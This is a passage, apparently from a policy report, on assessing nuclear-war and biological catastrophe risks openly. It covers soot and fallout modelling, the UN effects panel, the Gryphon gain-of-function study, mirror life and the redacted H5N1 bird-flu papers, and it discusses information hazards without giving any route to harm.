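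The National Academies committee thought that people with military knowledge could improve the scenarios. It asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that runs the US weapons laboratories, to convene experts and draw up a fuller set with a realistic mix of urban and other targets. The committee's research plan assigned the scenarios to "Military/intelligence" and the work on fuel, fires and smoke to civilian specialties such as fire science. This division is sensible because officials could publish a range of realistic target mixes without revealing any real targets, and atmospheric scientists would not need security clearances to use it.

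The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own, and its report does not estimate the outcomes of its scenarios, such as how far temperatures would fall after 150 detonations or how many people would starve. The committee recommended that US agencies pay for a series of comparisons in which several teams run different models on the same inputs, as climate scientists have long done. Differences between their results would then be easier to trace to a particular stage of the modelling.

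Congress also excluded radioactive fallout, the effect on which UNSCEAR had decades of measurements. The omission may matter less than it seems to if Toon is right about the relative death tolls. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture at a Stanford research centre, Toon suggests that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout, and that the collapse of farming could kill about ten times as many as the explosions. But local fallout is heaviest when weapons explode at or near the ground, as they would in attacks on missile silos, so the proportions depend on the targets.

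### Why fuel and smoke matter so much

A simple product gives the amount of soot that would reach the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where it can stay for years:

S = N × A × F × e × h

Here *N* is the number of fires, *A* the area of each, *F* the fuel burned per square metre, *e* the share of that fuel that becomes soot and *h* the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. In an invented example, 100 fires each cover 10 square kilometres and burn 200 kilograms of fuel per square metre, 2 per cent of the fuel becomes soot, and half the soot reaches the stratosphere. That puts 2 million tonnes of soot there. If the fires burn only 50 kilograms per square metre and 5 per cent of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the same attack puts 50,000 tonnes there, a fortieth as much. Halving the number of fires would only halve the soot. Errors in *F* and *h* also tend to reinforce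 each other, because a fire with more fuel is usually hotter and lifts its smoke higher.

The main scientific dispute of recent years concerns these two quantities. Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and their colleagues assumed a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons over cities, and estimated that about 5 million tonnes of soot would rise high enough to cool the world for years. In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory modelled the fires in detail and found that very little soot would get that high. Robock and Toon replied that the team's model city contained too little fuel. In 2020 scientists at Livermore found that both outcomes were possible. With little fuel, the smoke stayed low and rain soon removed it, while with dense fuel it rose into the stratosphere and cooled the surface for years.

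All three groups published their work, and their disagreement did not depend on secret war plans. Better evidence on fuel and smoke would also come mostly from open research. Toon says that satellites can now measure the types and volumes of buildings around the world. He adds that aircraft have sampled smoke from large wildfires, but nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings. According to Toon, no US agency has set up a research programme since the 2025 report recommended one. Classified files do not seem to hold a ready answer either, since an earlier National Academies study of nuclear risk methods found that the Defense Department's models focused on prompt effects and military objectives.

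According to Ross, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American weapons have generally doubted it. Ross attributes the doubts partly to the laboratories' interest in a nuclear strategy that keeps a first strike credible, and complains that their scientists do not collaborate with civilian colleagues, who learn of their work only through conferences and publications. This pattern is a reason to include both groups in any assessment, but it does not show which group is right about the fuel in a city. The Livermore result fits the pattern poorly, since a weapons laboratory found conditions under which the civilian scientists' forecast would hold.

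### The UN panel due to report in 2027

The United Nations has begun its own assessment, with a wider remit that includes fallout. The General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) created an independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War. Its 21 members are to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war on a local, regional and planetary scale, over days to decades. They may commission new studies, including modelling, and must identify where scientists agree and what needs more research. The General Assembly will consider the final report in 2027.

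Ireland and New Zealand introduced the resolution. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour, while India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States, which had abstained on the draft in committee, did not vote.

Britain's main objection to the panel was that everyone already knows how terrible a nuclear war would be. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, David Riley, the British ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said the panel "could not produce 'new' evidence" or bring the world closer to giving up nuclear weapons. He also found its objectives ill-defined and hoped voluntary contributions would cover its costs.

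Supporters replied that the old studies are out of date. The Princeton physicist Zia Mian told Diaz-Maurin (*UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*, 2024) that the UN had studied the subject in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s but not since, despite great changes in arsenals, society and the economy. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with weapons, adds in its *Statement in support of the scientific study* (2024) that low-yield and more accurate weapons have appeared, regional wars have become more likely and computer models have improved.

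Riley is right that no serious person doubts the devastation, but the science does not yet settle whether a country would lose a tenth of a harvest or most of several harvests after a distant regional war. Its government needs to know that to decide whether to store food, and how much. The panel can also commission studies, which weakens the objection that it cannot produce new evidence. The British doubts about whether the report will bring disarmament closer may prove justified, but that is a separate question.

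### Members, sources and progress

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the panel's members on 17 July 2025 (United Nations, *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War*). They serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments. Both sides of the smoke dispute have some representation. The members include Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos (New India Abroad, *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*), and Sébastien Philippe, the physicist who used declassified files to recalculate the French fallout doses (Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations*, 2025).

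Some members have strong views about policy. According to The Japan Times, Masao Tomonaga, a Nagasaki doctor who survived the atomic bombing of the city, told reporters after the first meeting that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Dubey had told the National Academies committee in 2023 that scientists should be even-handed about work with implications for national security. Ross took this as a sign of bias towards milder estimates, but a call for even-handedness is weak evidence of that. Tomonaga's remark is more of a problem, because he stated a conclusion at the start of a two-year review. A panel that uses open sources can still be credible despite such commitments, because readers can check its findings against the evidence.

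The resolution also serves as the panel's terms of reference. It requires the panel to work objectively, free from political influence and "on the basis of scientific peer review". The panel should consult as many scientists as possible, who may contribute presentations and written reports as well as published material. The resolution calls on UN bodies, including UNSCEAR, to supply data and studies, but only encourages member states to do so.

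The terms do not mention classified information, and they contain nothing like the IPCC's rule that reviewers can obtain a copy of any unpublished source. The panel would be wise to adopt such a rule itself, because otherwise a government could supply a convenient figure that nobody else could check. However, the resolution does not require governments to approve the wording, so a nuclear-armed state would not have the power over the text that it has over an IPCC summary.

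The panel held its first plenary meeting in September 2025 and elected the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as chair. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, Cetto (2025) told member states that the panel had formed three working groups. One studies blast, radiation, fires and climate, another covers the direct effects on people, farming and ecosystems, and the third deals with damage that spreads through economies, governments and infrastructure. The groups planned to meet every two to three weeks. They had begun to compile studies and discuss possible scenarios, and one member was acting as scientific secretary to keep their methods consistent. Shared scenarios will matter because an economist can't use a harvest estimate that assumes a different war.

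On 30 April 2026 the panel consulted governments, experts and campaigners in New York during the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records calls from civil society groups for transparency and regular contact with outside experts. The UN disarmament office's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026) lists a session scheduled in Geneva for the week of 14 September. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way. The panel has published no findings yet, so nobody can judge how well it has handled its sources.

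### Consequences without a likelihood

Scientists can use a declared scenario to estimate how much harm a war would do, but not how likely that war is. The National Academies committee called its four war scenarios plausible but assigned them no probabilities, and the UN panel's mandate covers the effects of nuclear war but not its likelihood.

History sets only a loose upper limit on the annual chance of nuclear war. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb. If the chance were the same every year, an annual chance of 3.8 per cent would still leave a 5 per cent probability of 77 years without one. The record therefore makes a much higher chance hard to believe, but it is consistent with both one in a hundred and one in a million. The chance has surely not been constant, however.

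Evidence about alerts, false alarms and leaders' fears could narrow the range of estimates, but governments often release it decades late. In 1990 a US presidential advisory board concluded that Soviet leaders might really have feared an attack during a NATO exercise in November 1983. The government kept the board's report secret until 2015, so anyone who estimated the likelihood of war from public evidence in the meantime would have missed one of the most alarming episodes of the Cold War.

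Publishing estimates of the consequences of nuclear war may change how likely it is. Sagan argued that a country which launched a successful first strike could still destroy itself through the climate, which should make leaders less willing to attack. Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute sponsored by US Strategic Command, saw the same effect as a danger. Diaz-Maurin reports that Yeaw told the National Academies committee in 2023 that deterrence would suffer if Russia and China came to think that fear of environmental damage would stop the United States from using its weapons. In Bostrom's terms, this makes even an honest estimate of the harm a commitment hazard. Yeaw's argument gives nuclear-armed states a motive to prefer low or vague estimates, but it does not give a scientific panel a reason to supply them. A panel also cannot tell from smoke and crop models whether Sagan's effect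 or Yeaw's would be stronger.

Governments can still use an estimate that gives no likelihood by supplying their own. Suppose a food reserve costs $1 billion a year and would save 10 million lives in one of the scenarios. If the yearly chance of that war is *p*, the reserve costs $100/*p* per expected life saved. That is $100,000 if the chance is one in a thousand, and $1 million if it is one in ten thousand. A government willing to pay $1 million to save a life should build the reserve unless it thinks the chance is below one in ten thousand. Officials with access to intelligence can judge the chance in private, and anyone can check the panel's figure of 10 million lives.

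## Judging biological risks without publishing routes to harm

A declared scenario for nuclear war reveals little that would help an attacker. Someone who reads that 400 warheads explode over cities is no closer to owning one, and the governments that own warheads have already made their plans. A biological scenario with the same detail would name a germ and explain how someone obtained, grew and spread it, so that scientists could check each step. Those steps, the risk pathway, may be what an attacker lacks. More readers could also use them than could use a nuclear scenario, because a small group with some trained members might manage a biological attack.

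An assessor can leave out the route and study something else, but each substitute covers only part of the risk.

| Method | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak scenario that names no agent | Spread, deaths, demand for hospital beds, value of a faster response | How likely the outbreak is, or whether a real germ would behave that way |
| Measures of preparedness | Gaps in laboratories, staff, stockpiles and plans | How leaders and the public will act in a crisis |
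| Historical rates | Frequency of common accidents, and an upper limit for rare ones | New kinds of attack, and anything that people hid or failed to notice |
| Expert forecasts | Overall probability of a disaster of a given size | Which weakness to fix first |

### Starting after the first infection

An agent-neutral scenario begins when someone has already caught the disease. It describes the disease only by numbers, such as the share of patients who die. Two of these numbers largely determine whether an outbreak takes hold. R₀ is the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune, and *k* measures how much patients differ. When *k* is low, most patients infect nobody and a few infect many. In a standard model, the probability *q* that the chain of infections from one patient dies out by itself satisfies

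q = (1 + R₀(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

If R₀ is 2 and *k* is 0.1, *q* is about 0.89, so only 11 per cent of single cases start a lasting outbreak. If all patients are about equally infectious, the figure is 80 per cent. A health ministry can use such calculations to decide how quickly it must find the first cases. They don't show how the first patient became infected, or which combinations of R₀ and *k* a real germ could have. A panel could therefore plan for a disease worse than any that could exist, and critics would struggle to prove this without discussing real germs.

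Preparedness is easier to inspect, but it is an uncertain guide to performance. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries, and both then suffered badly from COVID-19. Even so, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, after adjusting for population age and uncounted deaths.

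Few biological attacks are on record. Members of the Rajneeshee movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984 and made 751 people ill, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. Neither attack used a disease that spreads easily through a population, so they provide little evidence of how often someone might start a pandemic.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asks people how likely a disaster is without requiring them to publish a way of causing it. In its 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.8 per cent.

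The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 specialists and 22 experienced forecasters about a smaller disaster, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the chance at 0.3 per cent a year, which implies at least 300 expected deaths a year. The specialists thought the chance would rise to 1.5 per cent if language models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect that before 2030, but a model had already done it in a test by April 2025.

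That miss is a reason for caution, since the specialists were wrong on the one question that anyone could soon check. The main question will take much longer to settle, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely under either a low or a high estimate. The chance is 97 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent, and 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent. Specialists who have read the same papers may also share a bias. Forecasters' written reasons may describe a route to harm, so the organisers have to screen them, which leaves outsiders with less to check.

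### The Gryphon analysis

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. It then hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, to weigh their risks and benefits. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the contract was worth $1.1 million, and Gryphon posted a 1,001-page draft on its website in December 2015.

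The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on dual-use research, had written the brief. In its *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), NSABB asked for an analysis of accidents, theft, terrorism and the misuse of published results, as well as harm to farming and the economy. Security scenarios had to be plausible but did not have to follow real incidents.

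To estimate the risk from accidents, Gryphon multiplied the chance of an infection outside containment by the chance that the outbreak escapes local control and by the harm if it spreads worldwide. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, reported that only a small minority of accidents with even the most contagious influenza viruses would start a local outbreak, and that only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics.

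The first factor was the hardest to estimate. Most laboratory accidents begin with a human error, but Casagrande told the National Academies in February 2016 that the team had found very little data on such errors in biology, apart from some on animal bites. Gryphon borrowed error rates from other industries and mostly reported ratios. Suppose that accidents cause infections at the same rate *a* whether a laboratory works with a modified virus or its natural parent. If *e* is the chance of escape from local control and *c* is the harm, the modified virus is riskier by a factor of

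(a × e₁ × c₁) / (a × e₀ × c₀) = (e₁ × c₁) / (e₀ × c₀)

The unknown rate cancels out when the risk with a modification is compared to the risk without it. In one of Casagrande's examples, a modification makes an escape two to three times as likely and ten times as deadly, so the risk rises 20 to 30 times. But a funder cannot tell from this ratio whether the risk is acceptable, because a very small risk may still be very small after a 30-fold increase.

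Ratios also depend on the baseline. Gryphon's draft summary compared modified pandemic viruses with the 1918 influenza strain, which is so dangerous that most changes looked modest beside it. The minutes of a public meeting in January 2016 (NSABB, 2016) record two objections that nobody needed a security clearance to raise. Tom Inglesby said that the 1918 virus should not set the threshold of acceptable risk, and Kanta Subbarao of the National Institutes of Health said that the draft overstated people's susceptibility to it. By February Gryphon had allowed for the immunity many people gained in the 2009 pandemic, and no longer ranked the 1918 virus as the riskiest natural strain.

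Gryphon did make one absolute estimate. It knew of no infections at about 100 laboratories over 20 years, assumed that three had gone unnoticed, and calculated that such laboratories might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Three is also roughly the upper limit for the expected number of infections when none are seen, because at a true rate above 3 in 2,000 laboratory-years, the chance of seeing none would be below 5 per cent. But that reasoning assumes someone would have noticed every infection. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, pointed out that influenza often causes no symptoms, and that a researcher who fell ill would probably blame an infection caught outside work.

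Klotz used Gryphon's figures to estimate the risk from ten laboratories working for ten years on a contagious, laboratory-made bird flu. The estimated chance of a pandemic was only 0.000018, but Klotz assumed that one would kill 90 million people, which gives about 1,640 expected deaths, or 16 for each laboratory each year. Much the same inputs produce both an estimate of one pandemic every few thousand years, which sounds tolerable, and an estimate of 16 deaths a year, which does not. Casagrande called the absolute estimates the weakest part of the study and advised against basing policy on them.

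### How Gryphon treated deliberate misuse

Gryphon's work on security relied mainly on public sources, supplemented by interviews with intelligence and police professionals. In an earlier presentation under the same title, Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) matched seven kinds of actor, from foreign intelligence services to lone insiders, with twelve kinds of hostile act, and marked the combinations that had happened before. The team then modelled what would follow if an act infected one person or ten. It gave no probability for the act itself, and the working group that reviewed the study accepted that there was no way to estimate one (NSABB, 2016).

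Instead, Gryphon estimated that someone would have to covertly infect a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years for deliberate acts to be as risky as accidents. A covert infection is more dangerous than an accidental one because laboratories monitor their staff and can isolate them, but nobody is monitoring the victim of a secret attack. The range is uncertain because it depends on an accident rate that is itself partly guesswork. Even so, an open panel could usefully copy the method, because an official with secret intelligence can compare that intelligence with the published break-even rate without showing it to the panel.

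Gryphon was less careful about published information. If a method for giving a virus a dangerous trait was already in print, Gryphon counted the remaining information risk as zero, so it found minimal risk in further influenza studies. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, objected that people could combine new findings with old ones, and that laboratories with poor safety might repeat the experiments. Relman was right, because an attention hazard does not disappear when a method is published. Gryphon's public tables even sorted dangerous traits by whether a method had been published, which is close to the kind of list a cautious panel would withhold.

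The brief had asked the study to cover harm to farming and the economy, but Gryphon left both out because it thought the evidence too thin. The study also left out all other pathogens, some of which Casagrande said could pose similar risks, and laboratories unlike those the US government usually funds. The NSABB working group praised the study overall but complained that much critical information came from interviews, often without a good record of how reliable it was. Outsiders could not check those parts, even by reading all 1,001 pages.

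### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. Chemists can make some mirror-image versions, which interest drug developers because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Mirror life would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, 38 experts from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might get past the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They published a 300-page technical report alongside the article, according to SciTechDaily. Stanford University's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024) lists untreatable infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems among the dangers.

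The argument draws on immunology, ecology, synthetic biology and several other fields, so no single reviewer could judge all of it, and a short article could not give each specialist enough to test. Relman, a member of the group, said at CISAC's *Health Policy Forum* that they had looked for a fatal flaw and after several years "could not find one". Some members had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves (*Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks*, 2024), so they had an interest in finding a flaw. The group did not put a probability on the danger. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate (quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*).

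A public report on how feasible and dangerous a mirror bacterium would be is almost by definition an attention hazard. Timing was the group's best protection, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* puts that at least a decade away, so a malicious reader in 2024 gained nothing to use. The group's proposed defence was also unusual in asking scientists not to create the organism at all. That works only if the laboratories and funders that might take the intermediate steps know why they should stop, and a private warning to a few officials would not have reached them.

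Publishing still carried a risk. Drew Endy, one of the co-authors, had worried at the NSABB meeting in 2016 that calling research unacceptable might attract people with bad intentions. Relman answered that a stated norm would alert scientists who had never considered the consequences. For mirror life, Relman's argument is stronger than Endy's, because the work would take years of advanced research that a lone malicious person could hardly do. His argument would be much weaker for a hazard that someone could create now.

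More than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in the summer of 2025 and streamed a symposium on the science of mirror life to the public. The organisers also planned meetings in Manchester and Singapore that year. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life as one of the dangers when it set its Doomsday Clock.

### A scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention

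The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing body of scientists to assess such warnings. Its members discuss new science at review conferences, normally held every five years, and at smaller meetings in between. At the 2022 conference they created a working group to strengthen the treaty and asked it to design a mechanism to review science and technology. A leading proposal combines a forum open to experts from every member state with a smaller committee that would write reports. The working group decides by consensus and failed to agree on its chair's proposals in December 2024.

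In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), Wilfred Wan of SIPRI says the discussions are ongoing and recommends them as an example for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Until the members adopt a mechanism, it cannot have a binding rule on sensitive material.

Any such rule must account for the Convention's nearly 190 members, which include countries that the United States suspects of breaking it. A report marked "members only" would still reach the governments most able to misuse it. The committee would do better to write only what it is willing to publish, and to say what an advance makes easier or cheaper without giving the method. A few of its scientists could check each draft for hazardous detail before any government received it. Delegations should not do this checking, since they could call a finding dangerous when it was only embarrassing.

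### Whether defenders need the route

An assessment that leaves out routes to harm is too vague to guide some defences. An antitoxin works against only certain toxins, and a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA has to know which sequences to look for. Other defences hardly depend on the route. A government with 5 million essential workers, for example, can plan to give each of them a reusable respirator without knowing which airborne germ will arrive.

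Suppose a broad measure prevents 30 per cent of deaths from any attack, while a specific one at the same cost prevents 80 per cent of deaths from a single route. The specific measure saves more lives only if that route accounts for more than 37.5 per cent of all expected deaths. An open panel will rarely have grounds to believe that about a particular enemy, though an intelligence service may. The attacker may also switch to another route once the defence is in place.

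Vagueness has done more damage in regulation. In 2016 NSABB recommended extra review for research likely to produce a highly contagious and highly virulent pathogen, whatever organism the scientists started with. This definition names no agent or method, and the government adopted a similar one in 2017. Epstein reports that the health department reviewed only four projects under it in seven years. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might qualify. Either they misunderstood the definition or the department missed most of the work it was supposed to review, and clearer guidance would have helped either way.

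Regulators can give such guidance without publishing a route to harm. The NSABB working group attached examples of studies that would and would not need extra review. Officials can also publish how they apply a rule. *High Risk Research* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the health department tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens, and what the risks and precautions are, but does not report this more widely. GAO recommended publishing key information from the reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. A count of projects would not help anyone make a weapon, and it would have revealed the gap between four reviews and 63 survey answers much sooner. The companies that screen DNA orders do need a list of dangerous sequences, but they are few enough to receive it privately.

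## Letting selected experts see the secrets and publishing a shorter report

A company can screen DNA orders against a list that the public never sees. A government can extend similar trust to scientists by letting a few of them read secret files and publish what they conclude. The usual product is a two-tier report, an assessment issued in a full restricted version and a shorter public one. The procedure has five steps:

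1. The government investigates the experts' backgrounds and clears them to read secrets up to a certain level.
2. Officials brief the experts and lend them documents, but only those that the task requires, under the rule called need to know.
3. The experts write a full report, and reviewers with clearances comment on it.
4. Officials read the text and mark what the public may not see.
5. The experts publish what survives.

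Officials control what the experts read and what the public reads. Outsiders can rarely tell how much either kind of control changed the result. A US National Academies study of nuclear risk is a partial exception, because the Academies published two versions of the report.

### A study with an open phase and a classified phase

In 2019 Congress told the Defense Department to hire the National Academies to examine how the government assesses the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and how the results shape strategy. The Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes how their committee did this in two phases. In the first, members used only public information and wrote an unclassified report on scenarios, past research and methods. In the second, they held classified meetings over seven months with the agencies that assess these risks. The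 committee examined the government's methods but did not estimate the risks itself.

The committee included a retired admiral, several professional risk analysts and Gregory Parnell, who had helped expose the faults in the government's bioterrorism assessment. Three members of the first committee "could not serve" on the second and helped as unpaid consultants instead. The Academies did not say why, and clearances may have had nothing to do with it. But any panel that moves from open to secret evidence can lose members, because it can keep only those the government trusts with secrets.

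Even with clearances, the committee also lacked some of the information it needed. Its members could see material up to the Secret level, and they warned that information critical to their findings might exist at higher levels. Even at the Secret level, they did not receive the classified versions of the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy, the Nuclear Posture Review or a presidential memorandum on weapons of mass destruction. Congress had asked them to examine the assumptions about nuclear risk behind the national security strategy, and they had to do that part of their work without the main document.

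### What the first public version left out

The committee's full report contained Controlled Unclassified Information, which is unclassified material that agencies may not release freely. The National Academies therefore published an abridged version, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), and expanded it the next year. But they list the full report as classified in their catalogue, so readers cannot be sure whether the public versions came from a classified document.

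| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 5 | 9 |
| Conclusions | 4 | 8 |
| Recommendations | 0 | 1 |
| Chapter on the government's methods | 6 pages | 13 pages |
| Important documents the committee could not see | Not mentioned | Four named |

The 2024 version adds ten findings, conclusions and recommendations to those in the earlier one and drops one finding, about how the United States deters nuclear terrorism.

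The most useful additions concern US Strategic Command, which would direct American nuclear forces in a war. Its analysts assess the "risk of strategic deterrence failure", and the committee found few other official attempts to judge the overall risk of nuclear war. In 2023 readers learned that this assessment existed and roughly how it worked. In 2024 the National Academies added that analysts produce one for each nuclear-armed adversary and update it daily, and that the president received a briefing on it at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. They also disclosed that the Defense Department's requirements exclude accidental or inadvertent launches, small conflicts, and new technologies such as AI. Anyone who had seen the assessment's conclusion in 2023 without knowing about these exclusions could easily have mistaken it for an estimate of the overall risk.

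Other restored passages criticise the government more broadly. The committee found that other government agencies did not know about Strategic Command's tool or dismissed it. Both versions report that the Pentagon's models of nuclear explosions cover mainly immediate military effects, but only the later one explains that nobody had asked the modellers to cover most other effects. The National Academies also restored a warning that senior leaders take too little part in war games that simulate the use of nuclear weapons. The committee's text changed from saying in 2023 that a body to coordinate the agencies "could be useful" to saying in 2024 that such a body "is needed".

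Most of this would embarrass officials more than it would help an enemy. The warning about war games is a possible exception, since an adversary might be bolder if it expected American leaders to be confused in a crisis. The government presumably released the least sensitive material first, so the passages still missing could do more harm than the restored ones.

One of the committee's principles of good risk analysis is that analysts should present their work so that decision makers, people affected by it and independent reviewers can inspect the assumptions, models and results. The committee found that Strategic Command could share its general method for review by experts inside and outside the government without revealing its sources. However, it formally recommended only wider sharing among federal agencies.

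The study itself met the standard only in part. Its tables list which agencies briefed the committee and what methods they use, but readers cannot obtain the briefings. The committee did not judge how well the agencies carried out their analyses, and it had no opportunity to check the Department of Homeland Security's statement that suitable experts vet its results. The Academies named the seven outside reviewers, two of them from nuclear weapons laboratories, but kept their comments confidential. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies.

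The classified evidence did not lead the committee to change any conclusion from its first phase, which is the most encouraging result for an open panel. Public sources were apparently good enough for judging methods of risk analysis. The committee never tried to estimate how likely a war is, and public sources may be much worse for that.

### Regular public versions of a secret assessment

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and since 2008 has regularly published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case and place its likelihood and impact in broad bands. They omit some details from the public version for security or commercial reasons. The bands are too broad for a study of global catastrophes. In the 2023 edition, the top band for deaths began at just over 1,000, so it would cover both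 a bad terrorist attack and a war that killed half the population.

Publishing the conclusions did not prevent a serious mistake. The 2017 register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic, but only up to 100 from another new infectious disease. COVID-19, which belonged to the second category, later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The figure of 100 had been public for over two years, so secrecy cannot be the main reason nobody corrected it. But outsiders could see little of the reasoning they needed to challenge. In 2021 a House of Lords committee urged the government to be more open about the whole process.

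In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress every ten years on dangers including nuclear war, pandemics and new technologies. The secretary must explain any factors that limit the government's ability to assess them. Missing classified evidence is one such factor, and officials could usually name its subject without revealing its content. RAND published the first assessment in 2024. The lead author, Henry Willis, had also served on the Academies' nuclear committee.

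### The bird flu papers

The restricted part of a two-tier publication can also go to everyone with a legitimate use for it, instead of to a few cleared experts. American officials tried to arrange this for two scientific papers in 2011 and 2012.

Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands announced in September 2011 that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. The true death rate was probably lower because mild cases go uncounted. Fouchier called the altered virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had similar results. The US government had funded both teams, which submitted their papers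 to *Science* and *Nature*.

The government's biosecurity board, the NSABB, reviewed both papers. Holtcamp explains in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that its members, unlike most scientists, held Secret clearances, so they could take intelligence into account. In 2001, the mousepox team and its editors could not see what the government knew about the spread of smallpox.

In December 2011 all 23 members of the NSABB recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, they feared that someone might use the details to cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They thought this danger outweighed the benefits of full publication, such as helping scientists develop vaccines or watch for dangerous mutations in birds. They also worried about accidents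 in laboratories that repeated the work, but this was a secondary concern at the time, according to Resnik (2024) in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

The board could only advise, but the journals and the researchers agreed to remove the sensitive passages before release. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, who had defended publication of the milk-supply paper, made his journal's agreement conditional on the government producing a "written, transparent plan" for giving the details to responsible scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments to allow time for debate, but the pause lasted about a year.

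The World Health Organization brought 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries to Geneva in February 2012, and they agreed that the journals should publish both papers in full. Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, report that the group considered the research essential and saw no practical way to limit access to the results. Restricting access might also have damaged a new WHO agreement under which countries share influenza samples and the benefits of studying them. Fouchier's team had started from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia had stopped sharing samples in 2007 because it thought richer countries were profiting from them. Its government would probably have objected to the United States choosing who could read the results.

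Nobody managed to build the system Alberts had asked for. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, find a legal way to send them the details and keep the list up to date. NSABB member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed and that "no agency was willing to take it on". The US government could not simply classify a Dutch paper, and the Dutch government required an export licence for the manuscript, which made redaction even harder.

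Even a working system would have become less secure as it grew. If 200 laboratories received the details and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. With 20 laboratories it would be 18 per cent.

In late March the NSABB reviewed new versions of the papers and reversed its advice. Epstein reports that the vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. One reason for the reversal was the failure to find a distribution system. The board had also come to think the work less dangerous, partly because Fouchier had explained that the ferrets infected through the air did not die. It had received classified security information too, but the public cannot tell how much this affected the decision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

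The episode is only moderate evidence against restricted distribution. Officials had about three months to invent a system for two papers that were already written, and they needed the cooperation of several governments. The discoverers of the supposed type H botulinum toxin did share their bacterium with a few qualified laboratories. A panel that wants a restricted annex should therefore choose the recipients, the legal basis and the custodian before it writes anything sensitive.

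Giving experts clearances also did not settle the scientific argument. Resnik notes that experts' estimates of the risk of an accident with the altered viruses differed by several orders of magnitude. They disagreed because they lacked good data on accidents, which intelligence files were unlikely to contain.

### What an attestation is worth

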